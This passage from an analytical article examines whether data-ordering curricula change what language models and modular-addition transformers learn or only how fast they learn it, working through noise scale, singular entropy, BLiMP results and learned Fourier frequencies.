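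gradient noise scale = tr(Σ) / ‖G‖²

where tr(Σ) adds up the variances in all directions. If the variances add up to 50 and G = (3, 4), the noise scale is 50/25 = 2.

In models with 14 to 70 million parameters, random order often gave a higher noise scale than the curricula, especially late in training. In models with 160 and 410 million parameters, the difference was smaller and less consistent.

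Elgaar and Amiri interpret a lower noise scale as more stable training, but it could also mean that a model is less far along. As a model approaches a minimum, the average gradient shrinks, while the gradients of individual batches still differ. If G shrinks to (0.6, 0.8) and the variances stay the same, the noise scale rises from 2 to 50. The noise scale also depends on which texts are in each batch. A sorted stream puts similar texts together, so batches drawn from one part of it will tend to have more similar gradients. A fair comparison would measure every model on the same shuffled batches, at equal held-out loss.

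Their other internal measurement concerns the output head, the last layer of a language model. The head turns an internal vector of r numbers into a score for every word in the vocabulary. In a small model, r may be too small to represent all the distinctions that the text requires, and late in training the head can come to rely on only a few directions. Singular entropy measures this concentration. If pᵢ is the i-th singular value of the head's weight matrix divided by the sum of all of them, then

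singular entropy = Σ pᵢ ln(r pᵢ)

Despite its name, the score is 0 when all directions are equally strong and highest when one dominates. With r = 4 and shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the score is 1.22, close to the maximum of ln 4 ≈ 1.39.

At sizes up to 160 million parameters, singular entropy rose sharply late in the random-order runs but not in the curriculum runs. Loss in the random-order runs also got worse after improving for most of training. At 410 million parameters, the orders barely differed. The effect also needs long training, since the orders looked similar in runs of 10 to 60 billion tokens. The strict-sorting runs of Zhang and colleagues ended at 10 billion tokens.

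The curricula may have prevented this saturation or only delayed it. If a curriculum run showed the same rise at 400 billion tokens, a difference in speed could explain the result. Training the curriculum models for longer would test this, as would comparing their final checkpoints with random-order checkpoints from before the rise. Checkpoints can be matched by loss only down to the lowest loss the random-order run reached.

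### Better on one rule of grammar and worse on another

The grammar results are better evidence of a difference other than speed. Elgaar and Amiri used BLiMP, a set of tests in which a model passes an item if it assigns a higher probability to a grammatical sentence than to an ungrammatical one. Random guessing would score 50%. One test, on object gaps, pairs the correct "She found the vase that he might take" with the incorrect "She found what he might take the vase". In another, on superlative quantifiers, "No student read more than two books" is preferable to "No student read at least two books".

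The table shows accuracy at the end of training, in percent, by model size.

| Test | Order | 14M | 31M | 70M | 160M | 410M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object gaps | Random | 42.4 | 55.5 | 63.9 | 75.0 | 83.7 |
| Object gaps | Verb variation | 54.6 | 74.2 | 77.5 | 76.2 | 82.2 |
| Object gaps | Word frequency | 42.9 | 64.3 | 61.6 | 75.9 | 85.4 |
| Superlative quantifiers | Random | 61.9 | 63.1 | 75.5 | 95.3 | 85.6 |
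| Superlative quantifiers | Verb variation | 31.4 | 47.4 | 71.5 | 77.6 | 86.6 |
| Superlative quantifiers | Word frequency | 35.5 | 62.6 | 43.8 | 80.5 | 89.1 |

Averaged over the five model sizes, models trained in order of verb variation score 9 points above random order on object gaps, and those trained in order of word frequency score 14 points below it on superlative quantifiers. Elgaar and Amiri emphasise these two results, but the verb-variation models also score 13 points below random order on superlative quantifiers. At 31 million parameters, the verb-variation model is 19 points ahead on object gaps and 16 points behind on superlative quantifiers. If both skills improve steadily during ordinary training, a model that was only further along would be ahead on both.

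One reason for caution is that the small random-order models performed worse at the end of training than they had earlier. An earlier checkpoint may have done better on object gaps, in which case the curriculum preserved an ability instead of creating one. Comparing the curriculum models with every random-order checkpoint would settle this.

The second is noise. On a test of the scope of "only", models trained in word-frequency order scored 70% at 31 million parameters, 27% at 70 million and 72% at 160 million. Model size is unlikely to explain such swings. BLiMP has 67 tests, so comparing three curricula with random order gives 201 comparisons. Elgaar and Amiri reported the ones that passed a threshold. Suppose each score has a standard deviation of 8 points between seeds. The average difference over five sizes then has a standard error of 8 × √(2/5), or about 5 points. By chance alone,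 about 15 of the 201 comparisons would show a difference of at least 9 points, and about one would show a difference of at least 14. Comparing the three seeds at 14 and 31 million parameters could show how much scores actually vary.

### Sorting by vocabulary also sorts by source

Even a reliable difference in grammar might come from the sources of the texts rather than their difficulty. The training data combine many sources, each with its own vocabulary, so ordering the texts by word frequency puts more computer code from GitHub early, more medical abstracts in the middle and more web pages late. Elgaar and Amiri acknowledge that they can't separate the two effects.

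To test whether direction matters, a 31-million-parameter model was trained with the verb-variation order reversed. Its average accuracy on eight benchmarks was lower than with the original order for most of training, and the original order's late advantage disappeared. Singular entropy rose earlier and higher than with the original order but ended well below its level with random order. Grouping similar texts therefore seems to limit saturation in either direction, but the accuracy gain depends on the direction.

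However, reversing the order also changes which texts come last. The original order ends with varied prose and lists of verbs, and the reversed order ends with markup, lists and code. Most of the benchmark questions are in ordinary English, so the reversed model may have done worse because it had seen little ordinary English near the end of training. Elgaar and Amiri suggest sorting within each source and keeping the mix of sources constant, which would remove this problem. Another solution is to finish both runs on the same shuffled data. Zhang and colleagues did something similar, using a curriculum only as a warm-up before ordinary training, and report lasting gains of up to 3.5%. That design makes the most recent texts comparable, but a gain in average benchmark accuracy could still come from faster learning.

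The timing of a source may matter even without a curriculum, according to Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*. They studied 18 ordinary runs of Pythia models and measured how much each update moved the weights towards their final values. If θ is the current set of weights, θ* the final set and Δ the update, the contribution is

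‖θ* − θ‖² − ‖θ* − θ − Δ‖² = 2Δ·(θ* − θ) − ‖Δ‖²

For example, if the weights are 10 units from their final values and an update moves them 1 unit straight towards those values, the update contributes 10² − 9² = 19.

Literary texts contributed relatively more early in training, and texts about science and computers contributed relatively more later. The hardest fifth of the texts accounted for about 20% of the total early and late in training, but 25% in the middle. Word-frequency order thus puts computer code at a point in training where it would contribute comparatively little in a shuffled run. This doesn't show that the order is bad, because the measure depends on where a run ends up, and a curriculum run may end up somewhere different from a shuffled one.

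Nishida and colleagues also compared runs that differed only in their initial weights with runs that differed only in how the data were shuffled. A new shuffle changed the pattern of contributions somewhat more than new initial weights did. Because two random orders already produce different patterns, a curriculum should be compared with several random orders rather than one.

### The order in which skills appear

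A run that differs from the baseline only in speed learns its skills in the same order. If the baseline learns to copy words before it learns to translate them, a faster run will too.

To use this order as a fingerprint, we need to know how stable it is without a curriculum. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tracked 91 small tasks in ten models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. The tasks include copying a string, forming a plural, translating a word and drawing a simple logical conclusion. Some combine two steps, such as translating a word and then capitalising it. It recorded the first checkpoint at which each model reached 80% accuracy on each task.

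The rank correlation between two models' orders ranged from 0.64 to 0.93 and averaged 0.81. The training data seem to matter less than one might expect. Amber was trained mostly on natural language and Crystal on a mixture with much more code, yet their correlation was 0.87.

The result depends on how one defines learning a task. When Liu and colleagues instead recorded when a model reached a fixed fraction of its own best accuracy, the average correlation fell to about 0.5. This definition is odd for weak models. If the fraction is half, a model that peaks at 10% accuracy counts as having learned the task at 5%. A fixed threshold is also flawed, because tasks that neither model learns tie for last place in both lists, which raises the correlation.

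In 22 of 76 cases, a combined task emerged before at least one of its component tasks, so the order isn't fixed by logic either. A curriculum might therefore be able to change it, but none of these models was trained on deliberately rearranged data.

A single correlation can hide an important change. Suppose a curriculum moves one of the 91 tasks forward by 40 places and leaves the others in the same relative order. The 40 tasks it overtakes each drop by one place, so the rank correlation with the original order is

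1 − 6 × (40² + 40) / (91 × (91² − 1)) ≈ 0.99

So a researcher should compare the positions of individual skills too.

This would be a useful test for the four text orders. If every run on the random order learns superlative quantifiers before object gaps, and every run on the verb-variation order learns object gaps first, no single φ can align the runs. It would still take a separate test, such as an intervention on their activations, to tell whether the finished models also compute their answers differently.

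### Four orders of the same sums

In modular addition, a change of order had a much larger effect. LeDoux (2026), in *The Order Is The Message*, trained a two-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 9,973. The training set had 300,000 sums, only 0.3% of all possible ones. Each epoch used every sum once, in one of four orders:

- **Stride order** sorts the sums a + b by the remainder of a when divided by 99, and then by a. The first number therefore runs through 0, 99, 198 and so on, then 1, 100, 199 and so on. Every epoch repeats this order.
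- **Fixed random order** uses a single shuffle, repeated in every epoch.
- **Reshuffled order**, the usual method, draws a new shuffle for each epoch.
- **Answer order** sorts the sums by their answer and repeats this order in every epoch.

Training stopped at 99.5% test accuracy or after 5,000 epochs.

| Order | Epochs trained | Final test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Stride | 487 | 99.5% |
| Fixed random | 659 | 99.5% |
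| Reshuffled | 5,000 | 0.30% |
| Answer | 5,000 | 0.01% |

The reshuffled network memorised all its training sums but got almost no new ones right. When the sums were sorted by answer, even training accuracy stayed at 0.02%, about the level of guessing. The training set has only about 30 sums per answer, so each batch of 256 covers 8 or 9 neighbouring answers, and the next batch covers different ones. The network keeps adjusting to the answers in the current batch. Repeating an order is not enough by itself.

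LeDoux repeated the two successful orders with six seeds each. Fixed random order succeeded in all six runs within 700 epochs, and stride order succeeded in five. The other stride run stalled at 20–25% accuracy. LeDoux ran the reshuffled and answer orders with only one seed each.

Order can matter because each update changes the weights at which training computes the next gradient. After a step on batch A with learning rate η, the gradient of batch B is approximately

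∇L_B(θ) − η H_B ∇L_A(θ)

where H_B is the matrix of second derivatives of B's loss. The second term depends on which batch came before. For example, take a single weight θ = 0 and a learning rate of 0.1, and let A have the loss ½(θ − 1)² and B the loss (θ + 1)². Training on A and then B moves the weight to −0.12, while B and then A moves it to −0.08.

With reshuffling, A comes before B in about half of the epochs, so the effects of their order tend to cancel. A fixed order repeats the same small push every epoch. Over 400 epochs, identical pushes add up to 400 times one push, while pushes with random signs typically add up to about 20 times one push.

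LeDoux also estimated how much of an epoch's gradient depends on order. From the same checkpoint, he ran three extra epochs with different shuffles and averaged their gradients. He then split the actual epoch's gradient into the part along this average and the remainder, which was his estimate of the order-dependent part. The remainder accounted for 83–89% in all four orders, including 87% with reshuffling. This share was almost the same in networks that solved the task and networks that failed, so it is of little use for determining what a network has learned.

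### A frequency set by the order

The successful networks represent numbers on circles of different frequencies, as other modular addition networks do. In the stride-order network, the strongest frequency was 101. LeDoux attributes this to the stride of 99, since 9,973/99 is 100.7, which rounds to 101.

In stride order, consecutive values of a land at almost the same point on the circle of frequency 101. Each step of 1 covers 101/9,973 of a turn on this circle, so a step of 99 covers 9,999/9,973 of a turn, which is one full turn plus about 1°. Moving on to the next remainder shifts the starting point by 3.6°, so the starting point goes around the circle about once per epoch. On most other circles, consecutive values jump around.

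LeDoux tested the explanation by changing the stride. Strides of 50, 99 and 150 should give frequencies of 199, 101 and 66, and the networks' strongest frequencies matched all three in runs of 50 epochs. With a stride of 99, the strongest frequency was 101 for all six seeds, even though each seed also selected a different set of 300,000 sums. There are 4,986 distinct frequencies, so agreement by chance is extremely unlikely.

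Accuracy distinguishes these networks much less well than their frequencies do. Any network that adds correctly scores close to 100%, whatever its frequencies, and a network can reach that score earlier just because it learns faster. The strongest frequency can be traced to one particular feature of the training. Even the stride run that stalled at 20–25% accuracy had the same strongest frequency as the five that succeeded. Frequency 101 was already the strongest by epoch 3, while test accuracy stayed below 5% until about epoch 200.

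The fixed random order produced a different strongest frequency, 2,205, by epoch 7. LeDoux attributes this frequency to regularities that the shuffle contained by chance. Training several networks on the same shuffle with different initial weights would test that explanation, as the repeated strides did for 101.

For the two fixed orders, the conclusion also depends on which measurements are included. LeDoux measured how strongly each network concentrates on a few frequencies. When he plotted test accuracy against this concentration, the stride and fixed random networks followed nearly the same curve at different speeds. With only these two measurements, a single φ would fit both runs. But the networks' strongest frequencies differ, so their solutions differ in at least one detail.

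The sequence of batches may not be what matters, because sorting the sums also changes which ones share a batch. In stride order, the values of a in a typical batch lie within about 8° of each other on the circle of frequency 101, so each batch is lopsided at this frequency. Keeping the same batches but shuffling their sequence in every epoch would separate the two explanations. If the network still learned frequency 101, the sequence wouldn't be needed. LeDoux treats the grouping and the sequence as one property of the order and leaves separating them to later work.

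### A known mechanism reached by a different path

At first sight, the reshuffled network might just be slow. After 5,000 epochs, its accuracy was still slightly above the 0.01% expected from guessing. The learning rate had also fallen almost to zero by then, so the flat accuracy doesn't show that the network would never have learned to add.

But the events also came in a different order. The stride-order network's strongest frequency stood clearly above the background by epoch 14, long before the network fitted most of its training sums at about epoch 140. The reshuffled network had memorised every training sum by epoch 5,000 but still had almost no concentration on any frequency. If it learns to add later, it will have memorised the sums before developing its frequencies. No single φ can reverse the order of two events, so the two runs differ in more than speed. This comparison uses one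 reshuffled run, and more seeds would make it firmer.

On an easier version of the task, the difference looks like one of speed. LeDoux trained smaller networks to add modulo 97, using 26.6% of all possible sums. The networks solved the task with every order in the table below, which shows the average number of epochs they took over five seeds at three strengths of weight decay.

| Weight decay | Stride | Fixed random | Reshuffled |
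|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 230 | 230 | 253 |
| 0.05 | 390 | 381 | 437 |
| 0.01 | 1,375 | 1,206 | 1,776 |

The fixed orders needed 9% fewer epochs at the strongest weight decay and up to 32% fewer at the weakest. A researcher who saw only these numbers would probably call the result a speed effect. The same change in training can therefore look like a modest gain in speed when examples are plentiful, but appear to determine whether training succeeds when they are scarce.

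Whether the stride network has a new mechanism depends on the level of description. At the level of the algorithm, it adds with circles, like the networks other researchers have studied. Because 9,973 is prime, multiplying every number by a suitable constant turns a circle of frequency 2,205 into one of frequency 101 and leaves all the sums correct, so two networks that differ only in this way do the same computation with the numbers relabelled. Ordinary networks trained from different seeds also use different frequencies, and few researchers would say they use different algorithms.

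The set of frequencies may be more distinctive. In the stride network, the frequencies form a doubling series (101, 202, 404, 808 and so on). They appeared one after another during training, and the 14 strongest at the end all belonged to the series. Such a series could work like the digits of a binary number. The first circle would narrow the answer to a broad region, and each later one would locate it more finely. Fourteen is also the fewest binary digits that can label 9,973 different answers. This reading of the spectrum is only plausible, because LeDoux didn't test how the network combines its circles, and Zhong and colleagues had already found doubled frequencies in an ordinary Pizza network. Removing the frequencies one at a time would show whether the network depends on the whole series.

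LeDoux's evidence therefore supports the view that the order of the data made a known type of solution reachable and selected its details. Language models may not respond to order in the same way. In modular addition, every frequency is useful, so almost any regularity in a fixed order can push the network towards a working solution, which LeDoux acknowledges is special to the task. There is no comparable reason for an accidental regularity in the order of web pages to match a rule of grammar.

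The easier task lets us compare finished networks from all three orders. Modulo 97, LeDoux's rule gives a stride of 9 and a predicted frequency of 11. If the stride-order networks all rely mainly on frequency 11, while the main frequency in reshuffled networks varies by seed, the order selects among solutions that ordinary training also reaches. If the way neurons combine the two numbers also differs more between these groups than among reshuffled seeds, the order has changed that part of the mechanism too.
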